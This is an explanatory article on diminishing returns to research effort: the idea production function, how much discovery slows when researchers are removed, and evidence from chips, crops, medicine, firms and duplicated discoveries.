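# Diminishing returns to research effort, and how much discovery slows when researchers are removed

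## What are diminishing returns to research effort?

Diminishing returns to research effort means that each addition to the people, money and equipment in a field produces less new knowledge than the last. Economists who study growth built most of the theory, because they attribute the long rise in living standards to new ideas and want to know what produces them. The theory also applies to how much a field loses when a funding cut, hiring freeze or ban shrinks it.

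Suppose a field of 1,000 researchers makes 500 discoveries a year, and 100 of the researchers leave. If discoveries are proportional to the number of researchers, the field will make 450 a year. But some of the 100 may have been pursuing results that a colleague would have reached in the same year anyway, so the total might fall only to 480. It could also fall below 450 if the people who left supplied something that many others needed.

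The discovery rate is the amount of new knowledge that a field produces per unit of time, here 500 discoveries a year. Dividing it by the number of researchers gives the average contribution, half a discovery each. The marginal contribution is what the field would lose if one more person left. In the milder case, where the field loses 20 discoveries when 100 researchers leave, the marginal contribution is a fifth of a discovery. The average and marginal contributions can differ even when all 1,000 researchers are equally good at their jobs. Jones and Vollrath's textbook *Introduction to Economic Growth* compares research to a busy highway, where each driver ignores the slight delay that one more car causes everybody else, and those delays add up. A researcher who counts her own results sees half a discovery a year, but she usually cannot tell which of those results someone else was about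 to produce.

Economists express the response as an elasticity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the percentage by which an output changes when one input changes by 1 percent and the other inputs stay fixed. In the milder case, losing 10 percent of the researchers reduces discoveries by 4 percent, so the elasticity is about 0.4. It also equals the marginal contribution divided by the average contribution, which here is 0.2 divided by 0.5. If the elasticity is 1, a small cut in researchers reduces discoveries by the same percentage.

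### The idea production function

The usual way to put this into mathematics is the idea production function. The economist Charles Jones introduced its general form in 1995, and as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, recount, researchers have since applied it to computer hardware, farming and medicine as well as to whole economies:

growth of A = θ · A^(−β) · L^λ

A is the level of knowledge or technology, such as the yield of an acre of wheat or the number of transistors on a chip. Growth here means percentage growth, so going from a thousand transistors to two thousand counts as much as going from a million to two million. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) count ideas this way in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, though they concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways have been a more accurate title.

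L is research effort, in the simplest case a headcount. θ is a constant that sets the scale, and its value depends on the choice of units. When β is 0 and λ is 1, growth is θ times L, which is the model Paul Romer published in 1990. In that model, 1,000 researchers produce the same percentage growth every year forever, and 900 researchers produce nine tenths of it.

The exponent β describes how fast proportional progress gets harder as A rises. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth that a given effort produces. Bloom and colleagues estimated β at 0.2 for the density of transistors on chips, so each doubling cuts that growth by about 13 percent. They estimated β at 3.4 for the productivity of the US economy as a whole, where each doubling cuts it by about 90 percent.

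β can be above zero even when discoveries are not getting harder to make. Jones and Vollrath describe an economy whose researchers find exactly 100 new ideas every year. As the stock of ideas grows, 100 becomes a smaller share of it, so percentage growth falls towards zero even though the researchers are no worse at finding ideas. In that economy β is 1. When β is below 1, old ideas make new ones easier to find, an effect economists call standing on shoulders. When β is above 1, new ideas get harder to find because the easy ones are found first, which economists call fishing out. Many papers use φ instead of β, where β = 1 − φ.

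The exponent λ is the elasticity of the discovery rate with respect to research effort, holding existing knowledge fixed. Doubling the number of researchers doubles this year's progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.3 if λ is 0.4. Economists call this shortfall "stepping on toes" and usually attribute it to duplicated work. A factory with twice the inputs can always make twice as many of the same goods, but Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second copy of the same paper or blueprint is worth almost nothing.

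### Why harder problems do not make a cut cheaper

β and λ are easy to confuse because both make research look less rewarding. Consider a field of 1,000 researchers with a λ of 1 and a very high β. The easy problems were solved long ago, and each researcher now advances the field far less than a predecessor did forty years earlier. If 100 researchers leave, the problems are no harder or easier for the 900 who remain, and because λ is 1, growth falls by a tenth.

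The algebra is short. Growth just after the cut, divided by growth just before it, is

[θ · A^(−β) · 900^λ] / [θ · A^(−β) · 1,000^λ] = 0.9^λ

Both θ and A^(−β) cancel, because a cut in researchers does not erase what the field already knows. A high β lowers researchers' average and marginal contributions by the same factor, whereas a λ below 1 makes the marginal contribution smaller than the average. So the considerable evidence that research has become less productive over the decades does not by itself mean that losing researchers has a smaller immediate effect.

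Separating λ from β in historical data is hard because effort and knowledge grew together in most fields. Trammell suggests an experiment that would hold starting knowledge fixed. Different-sized groups of AI agents would work on the same research problem for the same amount of time, to show at what group size additional agents mostly repeat each other's work. Erdil and colleagues found that often none of the measures of research effort they tried fitted the historical data significantly better than a λ of zero, which would mean that effort has no effect on progress. Thin data and badly chosen measures of effort are likelier explanations, but the result is a reason to treat any single value of λ as a rough guess.

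The ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, is the return to research. It is the percentage by which the level of technology eventually changes when research effort changes permanently by one percent. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts r at about 0.83 for Stockfish, a chess program, and cites a figure of about 0.32 for the US economy. With r at 0.32, if US research effort stayed 10 percent below its former path permanently, technology would end up about 3 percent below where it would otherwise have been. The same proportional reduction in effort on Stockfish would lead to a shortfall of about 8 percent.

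A field with a low r can still slow sharply right after a cut in research effort. Suppose two fields both have an r of 0.5, one with λ at 1 and β at 2, the other with λ at 0.4 and β at 0.8. Permanently halving effort would eventually leave each field about 29 percent below its former path. Just after the cut, however, progress would fall by half in the first field and by only about a quarter in the second.

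### What a cut does at once

The discovery rate just after a cut, divided by the rate before it, equals the share of effort that remains raised to the power λ, because everything else cancels. The table gives this ratio as a percentage.

| Cut in research effort | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 90 | 92 | 96 |
| 50 percent | 50 | 59 | 76 |
| 90 percent | 10 | 18 | 40 |

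The table assumes that researchers are removed at random, regardless of ability, so removing a tenth of them removes a tenth of the research effort.

Bloom and colleagues use a λ of 1 as their baseline and 0.75 as a check, and say there is no consensus on the right value. The 0.4 column represents a badly crowded field. Values above 1 are possible if researchers make each other more productive. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) average another team's estimates for three subfields of AI research and get a λ of 1.40. At that value, a 10 percent cut in researchers would reduce progress by about 14 percent. They warn that the estimates come from years in which computing power grew very fast, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have been made possible by the added computing power.

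Crowding protects a field from small cuts much better than from deep ones. In the 0.4 column, removing the first 100 researchers lowers the discovery rate by 4% of its original level, while the last 100 researchers produce 40% of the original rate. The bottom row also implies that each remaining researcher makes four times as many discoveries as before. That is believable if ten people had been racing for every result, but hard to believe if most researchers in the field work on separate problems. An estimate of λ from small changes in effort is weak evidence for such a large increase.

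Trammell objects to a constant λ at the other end of the scale, where effort is very large. He argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for others, yet the formula implies that enough effort could. Bloom and colleagues expect duplication and a shortage of talent to reduce returns more when a field tries to double its research within a year than when it grows gradually. A λ that fits decades of slow growth may therefore not fit a sudden increase or decrease in research.

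Chan and colleagues think AI would probably advance far more slowly with a tenth of its present human researchers, or with the same researchers working at a tenth of their speed. These cases differ in the formula. With a tenth of the researchers, less of the work would overlap, and at a λ of 0.4 progress would fall to 40 percent of its present rate. If everyone and everything in the field ran at a tenth of the speed, researchers would duplicate the same work, only later, and progress would fall to 10 percent whatever λ is.

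### Who leaves, what stays, and when the counting stops

In a real field, the loss depends first on who leaves. The marginal researcher is the person who would be the first to go if the field shrank, or the last to be hired if it grew, and a marginal cut removes the people expected to contribute least. Suppose the 100 who leave are half as able as the average researcher. The field then loses a tenth of its people but only 5 percent of its effort, and the discovery rate falls by 5 percent if λ is 1, or by just under 4 percent if λ is 0.75. A marginal cut can therefore reduce discovery by a smaller percentage than it reduces headcount, even when nobody duplicates anyone else's work.

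Whether a study's λ already includes this difference in ability depends on how the study measures effort. Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the wage of skilled workers, so a less able and worse-paid recruit counts for less than one researcher, whereas a headcount counts everyone equally. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimate in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that the average ability of researchers fell substantially as the research workforce expanded, so the choice of measure matters. They call this decline a composition effect and argue that it accounts for a good part of what looks like ideas getting harder to find.

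How much discovery slows also depends on whether laboratories, instruments and computers remain when researchers leave. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, an analysis of AI software research, treats effort as an even blend of researchers' thinking and computing power for experiments. It assumes a λ of 0.6 for the blend, or 0.3 for the thinking alone. With those values, a field that loses half its researchers would progress at about 81 percent of its former rate if it kept all its computing power, and at about 66 percent if it lost half of that too.

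Such a blend may overstate how easily machines can replace people. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) studied American research from 1968 to 2019, measuring output by patent applications. They found that equipment and researchers are complements, meaning that each is more productive when there is plenty of the other. If so, a deep cut in staff would leave equipment idle and slow discovery more than the even blend implies.

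The loss also depends on how long the researchers are gone. With λ at 1, a field that loses a tenth of its researchers for one year and then gets them back loses about five weeks of progress. If they never come back, the field at first falls further and further behind its old path. How far behind it ends up depends on β, because others can later make the discoveries that the missing researchers would have made. The loss after one year depends on λ, while r is a better guide to the loss after fifty years.

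## Has research become less productive as it has grown?

Research has become much less productive by the usual measure, which is economic growth per unit of research effort. Bloom and colleagues, whose paper is the starting point for most of the debate, estimate that this productivity halves about every 13 years in the US. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

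### Counting effective researchers

The calculation divides a growth rate by what Bloom and colleagues call the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the average earnings of American men with at least four years of college. In an example from *Are ideas getting harder to find? A short review of the evidence*, Clancy's review of the debate for the OECD, an industry that spends $20 million when scientists earn $20,000 has 1,000 effective researchers, and so does one that spends $80 million once salaries have reached $80,000. Without this adjustment, rising salaries alone would make research seem less productive every year. The effective number exceeds the real headcount because some of the money buys equipment.

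For the economy as a whole, research productivity can be measured by dividing growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that extra labour and machinery do not explain, by research effort. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold and TFP growth fell by a little under half. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, mostly because effort rose.

That figure is based on a λ of 1, which means that 23 times the effort of the 1930s should have produced 23 times the growth. If λ were 0.4, it should have produced only 3.5 times the growth, and the fall in productivity would shrink to about sixfold. Bloom and colleagues accept that λ affects the size of the decline, but point out that it does not affect the direction.

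### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

Research productivity could fall across the economy yet stay steady within each line of research if effort were spreading over more and more products. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at single technologies. The table shows some of their results.

| Case | Period | Rise in effort | Fall in research productivity | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 13 |
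| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 10 |
| Corn yields, seed research | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7 |
| Wheat yields, seed research | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 11 |
| Breast cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold | 7 |
| Sales of listed firms | three decades | 4-fold | 9-fold | 6 |

The best-known case is computer chips. For more than four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or grew by 35 percent a year, a pattern known as Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, and found that the same doubling took more than 18 times as many effective researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Industry-wide estimates of this multiple range from 8 to 26, depending on which spending counts as chip research.

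Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015 while seed research grew many times over, so research productivity generally fell. The one exception is that productivity in cotton research rose by 1.3 percent a year when research on pests and weeds was included.

For medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured output in years of life saved, because US life expectancy has risen by a fairly steady number of years per decade. They measured effort by the number of papers or clinical trials on a disease. In the mid-1980s, each published breast cancer trial corresponded to about 16 years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006 the figure was below one. But productivity in cancer research had risen from 1975 until the mid-1980s, so research in some fields seems to get easier before it gets harder.

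Sales growth per effective researcher fell on average among listed US firms, although it rose in 12 to 22 percent of them, depending on how many decades of data each firm had. Clancy cites work by Boeing and Hünermund that found similar declines among firms in China and Germany.

### The logarithmic law

An older, simpler rule describes the same pattern. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate discoveries came at a steady rate while the resources of science grew exponentially. He inferred that total first-rate discoveries rise with the logarithm of total resources, so each tenfold increase in resources adds the same number of discoveries. Owen Cotton-Barratt later reached this "law of logarithmic returns" by asking how the difficulty of problems varies within a field.

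The derivation's two assumptions are that difficulty is spread evenly over orders of magnitude and that researchers solve the easiest problems first. For example, a field might have 100 problems that take between 1 and 10 researcher-years each, another 100 that take between 10 and 100, and so on. The first hundred would then take about 390 researcher-years in total, the next hundred about 3,900, and the hundred after that about 39,000.

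In symbols, let there be (k/x)·dx problems with difficulty between x and x + dx, starting from an easiest difficulty D₀. When researchers have solved everything up to difficulty D, the number of solved problems N and the total effort E are

N = ∫ (k/x) dx = k · ln(D/D₀)

E = ∫ x · (k/x) dx = k · (D − D₀)

Both integrals run from D₀ to D. Eliminating D gives

N = k · ln(1 + E/(k·D₀))

Once E is large, every tenfold increase in total effort adds about 2.3k solutions. If effort grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, and so does the number of solutions, as Rescher had observed.

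Some chemical elements were much harder to discover than others. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* contrasts phosphorus, which a seventeenth-century experimenter found in his own urine, with element 117. To make element 117, an international team produced berkelium in Tennessee, shipped it to Russia and bombarded it with a rare form of calcium, creating atoms that lasted a few milliseconds.

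Cotton-Barratt gives new drugs as another example, since annual US approvals have stayed roughly level while spending has grown exponentially. He expects the law to hold best in the middle of a field's life, with higher returns at the start and lower ones near the end. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors in mature fields rose with the logarithm of the total number of contributors. In young fields it rose with the square root, so four times as many contributors meant twice as many first-rate ones.

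Under the law, returns diminish as a field's total past effort grows, but its output in a given year is still proportional to its effort that year. If the problems now within reach take D researcher-years each, a field of L researchers solves L/D of them a year, and a field that loses a tenth of its researchers solves a tenth fewer. If every solution also improves a technology by the same proportion c, the law becomes the idea production function, with λ equal to 1 and β equal to 1/(ck).

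But Rescher's observation does not prove that science works this way. A field whose extra researchers contributed nothing would also make a constant number of discoveries a year as its staff grew.

### Is percentage growth the right yardstick?

Clancy finds that people widely agree on the data but dispute how to interpret them. Between 1980 and 2008, the amount of US corn research stayed roughly constant, and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year. As yields grew from about 100 bushels per acre to 150, that annual gain fell from 1.5 percent to 1 percent. The productivity of corn research therefore held steady if measured in bushels but fell by a third if measured in percentage growth.

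For transistors, it matters enormously whether progress is measured in absolute numbers or percentages. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues calculate in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021) that research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014 if each idea added a fixed number of transistors to a chip. Michael Webb, one of the four economists who wrote the original paper, defended percentages at the conference that Slate Star Codex describes. A material that makes transistors 5 percent smaller lets a manufacturer fit about 5 percent more of them on a chip, whether the chip previously held a hundred or a million.

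That argument is good for chips but weaker for crops and medicine. Guzey and colleagues object that the original paper measures progress in percentages for crop yields but in absolute gains for life expectancy, though both rose in a straight line. They argue that anyone who defines an idea to fit the historical trend will always find a steady flow of ideas, and therefore falling productivity wherever the number of researchers has grown. The four economists reply that ideas have no natural unit and that their paper is about exponential growth, which underlies the long rise in living standards. They add that if even straight-line progress takes exponentially more research, exponential progress must be getting harder.

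Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex doubts that the finding should surprise anyone. If the growth rate had risen in proportion to the 25-fold increase in researchers, the US economy would be growing by about 50 percent a year, which nobody expected.

The dispute over whether to measure progress in absolute or percentage terms is about β, and it doesn't affect the immediate proportional loss from a cut in research. Suppose corn yields 150 bushels and a cut reduces the yearly gain from 1.5 bushels to 1.35. Growth then falls from 1% to 0.9%. Both measures fall by a tenth because the yield at the moment of the cut is the same.

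### How well do the case studies hold up?

Guzey and colleagues also criticize the measurements, and their strongest criticism is of total factor productivity (TFP). In the United States, TFP fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its income per person had doubled. Recessions and badly allocated capital affect TFP, as do inventions, so the 41-fold figure is a loose guide to what researchers achieved.

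Guzey and colleagues' criticism of the chip figure is less damaging. They reduce the 18-fold rise in effort to eightfold by excluding research on other products, an adjustment Bloom and colleagues had already made. They then suppose that only half of the remaining work concerned transistor density, that a fall in average talent made each researcher a quarter as productive, and that ageing companies halved productivity again. On those assumptions, ideas for better chips became twice as easy to find. Guzey and colleagues present this as an exercise, and say they find it extremely unlikely that the number of researchers needed for a doubling stayed constant. The exercise shows that the multiple could be far from 18, and that some of the decline may reflect changes in the people and firms doing the research rather than harder problems.

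Critics also argue that progress comes mainly from new kinds of technology, so studies of old ones are bound to find decline. But research productivity also fell in whole firms and in medicine. This partly counters the objection, because firms can change their products and medicine has moved from antibiotics to gene therapy.

### Inventions and growth inside firms

Research may produce fewer inventions than it used to, or inventions may do less for growth. The original calculation combines these two possibilities. A newer challenge to it, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), examines them separately by linking US patents to confidential Census records on nearly all private employers from 1977 to 2021.

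In the first step, Fort and colleagues found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. The ratio fell among listed firms, but these firms hold a shrinking share of American patents, and even their heavily cited and unusually original patents per dollar increased. Fort and colleagues adjusted spending for consumer prices rather than wages. Because skilled wages have generally risen faster than prices, this makes measured research effort grow faster and biases the estimate toward showing a decline.

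The second step was also steady. Over four decades, firms whose stock of patents grew faster consistently had faster growth in sales per worker. The decline was in the growth that remained after allowing for patents. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* suggests possible causes, including slower spread of ideas from leading firms to the rest, incumbents who use political connections to hold back competitors, and slower growth in the labour supply, which has reduced the rate at which new firms start.

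Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) reached a similar conclusion, also using Census data. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, they found that an extra dollar of research raised productivity in US manufacturing firms by more in recent years than in the 1970s. They attribute the weak overall growth to competitors making each firm's advances obsolete sooner.

If these studies are right, estimates based on TFP overstate how much harder invention has become. But firms don't patent all their ideas, and Fort and colleagues concede that unpatented ideas could have become both more important and harder to find.

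Fort and colleagues also estimate something closer to λ. When a firm increased its research spending by 1 percent, its patents rose by about 0.26 percent in the late 1970s and by about 0.48 percent in the 2010s. At the later value, a firm that cut its research by a tenth would obtain about 5 percent fewer patents. This does not carry over directly to a whole field, which may lose less than the firm if a rival patents what the firm would have found, or more if the rival was relying on the firm's discoveries. They also caution that their estimates are not causal. A firm may have spent more in the years when it had better prospects.

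### The mathematics surge of 2026

All these trends come from research by people using the tools of their time. In 2026 AI brought a new kind of effort to mathematics, which isn't included in a count of mathematicians. In September the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a massive AI-powered effort to solve it, before the original project has reached its full potential (quoted in Willison, 2026). Open problems can therefore be solved faster even if the number of mathematicians stays the same.

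Counts of solved problems can overstate the pace of new discovery. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website listing the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but some of those solutions were years old and had only just come to light. Good problems may still be running out despite the surge. In the passage that Willison quotes, Tao also described the stock of fruitful open problems as being mined "in a non-renewable fashion". Faster solving uses up the easier problems sooner, as the logarithmic law would predict.

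### Why the history does not reveal λ

Erdil and colleagues could not estimate λ and β separately from the US data for 1948 to 2014, because research effort and TFP had risen together, with a correlation of 0.974. As a result, the 66 yearly observations provided about as much information on the two exponents as three would have if effort and TFP had been uncorrelated.

When research effort and technology both grow steadily, their growth rates determine only the ratio of λ to β. Suppose effort has grown by 5 percent a year for decades and technology by 1.5 percent. A λ of 1 with a β of 3.33 fits this history, and so does a λ of 0.4 with a β of 1.33. But if a tenth of the effort disappeared tomorrow, technology's growth rate would fall by 10 percent in the first case and by 4 percent in the second.

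Erdil and colleagues' best estimate of λ is 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, so they could not reject a λ of zero at the usual level of significance (p = 0.13). If λ were zero, research effort as measured here would have no influence on TFP, and r, the return to research in the US economy, would also be zero. The figure of 0.32 for r comes from setting λ to 1 and dividing by a β of 3.1, the estimate in the published 2020 version of the original paper. (The 2017 working paper had 3.4.) Other positive values of λ would give a similar r, since β would change along with λ. When Erdil and colleagues kept only the positive values, they got an r of about 0.25, give or take 0.06. Anyone who uses 0.32 has already assumed that more research causes more growth, which is reasonable but has to be supported by other evidence.

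The chess program Stockfish allowed a better estimate because effort and progress did not rise in step. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests that developers completed each day on a shared platform. They estimated λ at 0.39 (standard error 0.08), which implies that running 10 percent fewer tests would slow progress by about 4 percent. This is still not a clean experiment, because developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, and each test uses computer time as well as a programmer's attention.

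If λ is 1, the long decline in research productivity means that removing a thousand effective researchers from the US economy today would reduce growth by about a fortieth as much as it would have in the 1930s. The decline also suggests that a hiring freeze would slow growth, even if nobody left. With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, holding research effort constant would halve a growth rate of 1.4 percent in about 23 years.

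Losing a tenth of today's researchers is a different question, because a tenth is now far more people. The immediate loss depends on λ, and decades of smoothly rising effort contain almost no information about λ. Measuring it requires cases in which research effort changed sharply before the stock of knowledge had time to change.

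## Why might twice the researchers make less than twice the discoveries?

Doubling the number of researchers may not double a field's discoveries, even if all are equally able. The added researchers may repeat work that others are already doing, take on less promising projects, or add to what everyone has to read. They may also compete for attention, or have to wait for results that nobody has yet. Each of these can put λ below 1, but how much discovery slows when a field shrinks depends on which of them apply.

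### Duplicated discoveries

Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases, which sociologists call multiples. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further and proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in the essay *Classics in Historiography of Science*). If he was right, someone else should usually make the discoveries that a lost researcher would have made.

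A simple model shows how much protection this gives. Suppose researchers choose problems independently, and would find each result within reach μ times a year on average if nobody stopped on hearing of another's success. The number of finders then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of independent chance events. The chance that nobody finds a given result is e^(−μ), so

share of results found = 1 − e^(−μ)

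Halving research effort halves μ. The table shows how many discoveries are lost to cuts of different sizes, as a percentage of the number the field was making before the cut.

| Average finders per result (μ) | Results found (%) | Discoveries with two or more finders (%) | Loss from a 10% cut | Loss from a 50% cut | Loss from a 90% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 9.6 | 49 | 90 |
| 1 | 63 | 42 | 6.1 | 38 | 85 |
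| 3 | 95 | 84 | 1.8 | 18 | 73 |

In this model λ equals μ/(e^μ − 1), which is also the share of discoveries with exactly one finder. This is because when a researcher leaves, the field loses only the discoveries nobody else made. At a μ of 3, λ is about 0.16. Cutting 90 percent of researchers from that point would reduce discoveries by 73 percent, because λ rises as fewer discoveries have a second finder. Extrapolating from a small cut, with λ held at 0.16, would predict a loss of only about 30 percent.

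Counting multiples therefore gives a rough value for λ, as far as duplication is concerned, and the counts are low. *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of the evidence from New Things Under the Sun, puts the rate at about 2 to 3 percent for academic papers. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 percent said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2 percent said it had happened on their current project. Duplication is even rarer among patents. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, while inventors filed millions of successful applications.

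The best data come from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Teams deposit their results in a shared database, which keeps them secret until publication, usually for two to six months. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these records to find cases where two teams had independently finished the same structure. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects. A team that had submitted a paper had about a 3 percent chance of losing a race before publication. The 822 structural biologists they surveyed guessed 27 percent on average, so scientists' sense of how crowded their field is may be a poor guide to λ.

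If 3 percent of discoveries have two or more finders, λ is about 0.97, and a field that loses a tenth of its researchers loses 9.7 percent of its discoveries. But these counts miss people who were working towards a result and stopped when they heard that someone else had found it. The blog post *busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011) models this for mathematics, where a second proof counts as independent only if it arrives before word of the first has spread. If other mathematicians would prove a given theorem once every five years on average, and news takes six months to travel, only about 10 percent of theorems would get a second independent proof. Yet without the first prover, others would have proved 63 percent of the theorems within five years. A low count of multiple discoveries therefore shows that few would have been made by someone else at about the same time, but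 it is weaker evidence about whether someone would have made them later.

Duplication is also concentrated on the most important problems. In structural biology, according to New Things Under the Sun, the most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Suppose a field has 10 major problems within reach, each with a μ of 3, and 90 minor ones, each with a μ of 0.1. Halving the field's effort would reduce the number of discoveries by about a third. But if each major discovery is worth ten minor ones, the total value of the discoveries would fall by only about a fifth.

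Duplicated work can still be useful. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed out that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed. A hard problem may need ten teams for a good chance that one succeeds, so a funder who pays for only one to avoid duplication may get no solution. Merton added that scientists often overlook a discovery until someone makes it again. The Poisson model allows for failed attempts but not for overlooked discoveries, since it assigns no value to repeat discoveries. This omission makes it understate the loss from cutting researchers.

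### The best projects first

Losing a tenth of its researchers can cause a field to lose less than a tenth of its discoveries, even if no two researchers ever work on the same thing. Suppose 1,000 researchers take the 1,000 best projects available, one each. If 100 of them left and the rest switched projects where needed, the field would give up only the 100 least promising projects.

How much this matters depends on how quickly projects get worse down the list. If the value of the project ranked n is proportional to n^(−a), with a between 0 and 1, the total value of the best L projects is approximately proportional to

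∫ n^(−a) dn = L^(1−a)/(1 − a)

where the integral runs from 0 to L. So λ is 1 − a. With a at 0.25, the 1,000th project is worth about 18 percent as much as the best one and 75 percent as much as the average one, and dropping the last 100 costs the field just under 8 percent of its output.

Ranking makes the 1,000th project worse than the first within the same year, whereas fishing out, the similar effect that raises β, makes next year's projects worse than this year's. With ranking, a project that nobody takes up this year is usually still available the next.

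Giving up the worst projects first protects discovery only if researchers can tell good projects from bad ones in advance. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) treats the choice of what to test as a prediction about which of a vast number of possible combinations will work. Scientists have traditionally made this prediction with theory or intuition, and increasingly make it with AI. If their predictions were no better than chance, the last project would be worth as much as the first on average, and λ would be 1. The protection also fails if the remaining researchers cannot switch projects. When a specialist on an important problem leaves and no colleague has the training to take over, the field loses a good project while worse ones continue.

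Competition can also lower the quality of research. *Race to the Bottom*, by Hill and Stein, presents a model, tested on structural biology, in which the projects with the most potential attract the most researchers, who then rush for fear of losing the race and do lower-quality work. A smaller field might do its most important projects more carefully, which would offset part of the loss from having fewer researchers.

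### Keeping up with the field

Researchers have to learn what others have found before they can add to it, and a bigger field produces more to learn. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) models this burden mathematically. Each of N researchers has a whole-number level of knowledge and acts at random moments, on average once per unit of time. When she acts, she can innovate, which raises her level by one, or assimilate, which means copying the level of someone who knows more.

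In the most favourable version, everyone can see who is ahead. Researchers at the front innovate, and anyone behind copies them. Just after a breakthrough, one person is at the front. The next action, by a researcher picked at random, produces another breakthrough only if that same person takes it, which has a probability of 1/N. Otherwise, someone else catches up, two people are at the front, and the probability rises to 2/N. The chance that n actions pass without a breakthrough is

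(1 − 1/N)(1 − 2/N) … (1 − n/N) ≈ e^(−n²/2N)

This is the same calculation as in the birthday problem, which asks how many people it takes before two share a birthday. The community makes a breakthrough about every √(πN/2) actions. Since it takes N actions per unit of time, it makes about √(2N/π) breakthroughs per unit of time.

The speed of progress therefore grows with the square root of the number of researchers, so λ is 0.5. About one action in 12 is an innovation in a community of 100, and about one in 40 in a community of 1,000, with the rest spent catching up. Losing a tenth of the researchers slows progress by about 5 percent rather than 10, because the front moves more slowly and the remaining researchers spend less of their time catching up.

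In the least favourable version, nobody knows who is ahead. Researchers choose at random between innovating and copying a random colleague, who may know less than they do. Their speed then has an upper limit, however many of them there are. If they innovate half the time, two researchers advance at about 0.72 levels per unit of time, and an infinitely large community at about 1.36. A large field of this kind could lose most of its members and slow down only a little. Nunn and colleagues also found that the best share of time to spend on innovation falls as the community grows.

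They suggest that this burden could explain part of the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues attributed to ideas getting harder to find. Some of the decline would then be attributed to λ instead of β. But they have not fitted the model to any real field, and its results depend on knowledge being a single ladder that everyone has to climb. They suspect that knowledge is more like a tree, with many branches growing from one discovery. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on ten unconnected branches, 100 on each. Removing ten people from every branch would slow the field by about 5 percent, as before. Closing one branch would remove the same number of people but slow the field by 10 percent, because what the other researchers know is of no use on that branch.

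### Competition for attention

A discovery does little for a field until other researchers notice it. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that new ideas are less likely to get noticed in large fields, because readers and reviewers with too many papers to consider fall back on the famous ones they know, and because new ideas that arrive close together prevent each other from spreading. Chu and Evans tested this on 90 million papers in 241 subjects, linked by 1.8 billion citations.

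Citations were more concentrated in the top papers when a field published more. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 percent when it published 100,000. The ranking of the 50 most-cited papers also changed less from year to year. Across all fields, the correlation between one year's ranking and the next was 0.25 when a field published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 when it published 100,000.

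Chu and Evans also measured disruption. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers that cite it tend not to cite the older work it built on, which suggests that the paper replaced that work. The table gives their estimates of the share of papers that were disruptive and the share that ranked in the top 5 percent for disruption. The numbers of papers are those shares multiplied by the size of the field.

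| Papers a year | Disruptive (%) | Number | Highly disruptive (%) | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49 | 490 | 8.8 | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27 | 2,700 | 3.6 | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13 | 13,000 | 0.6 | 600 |

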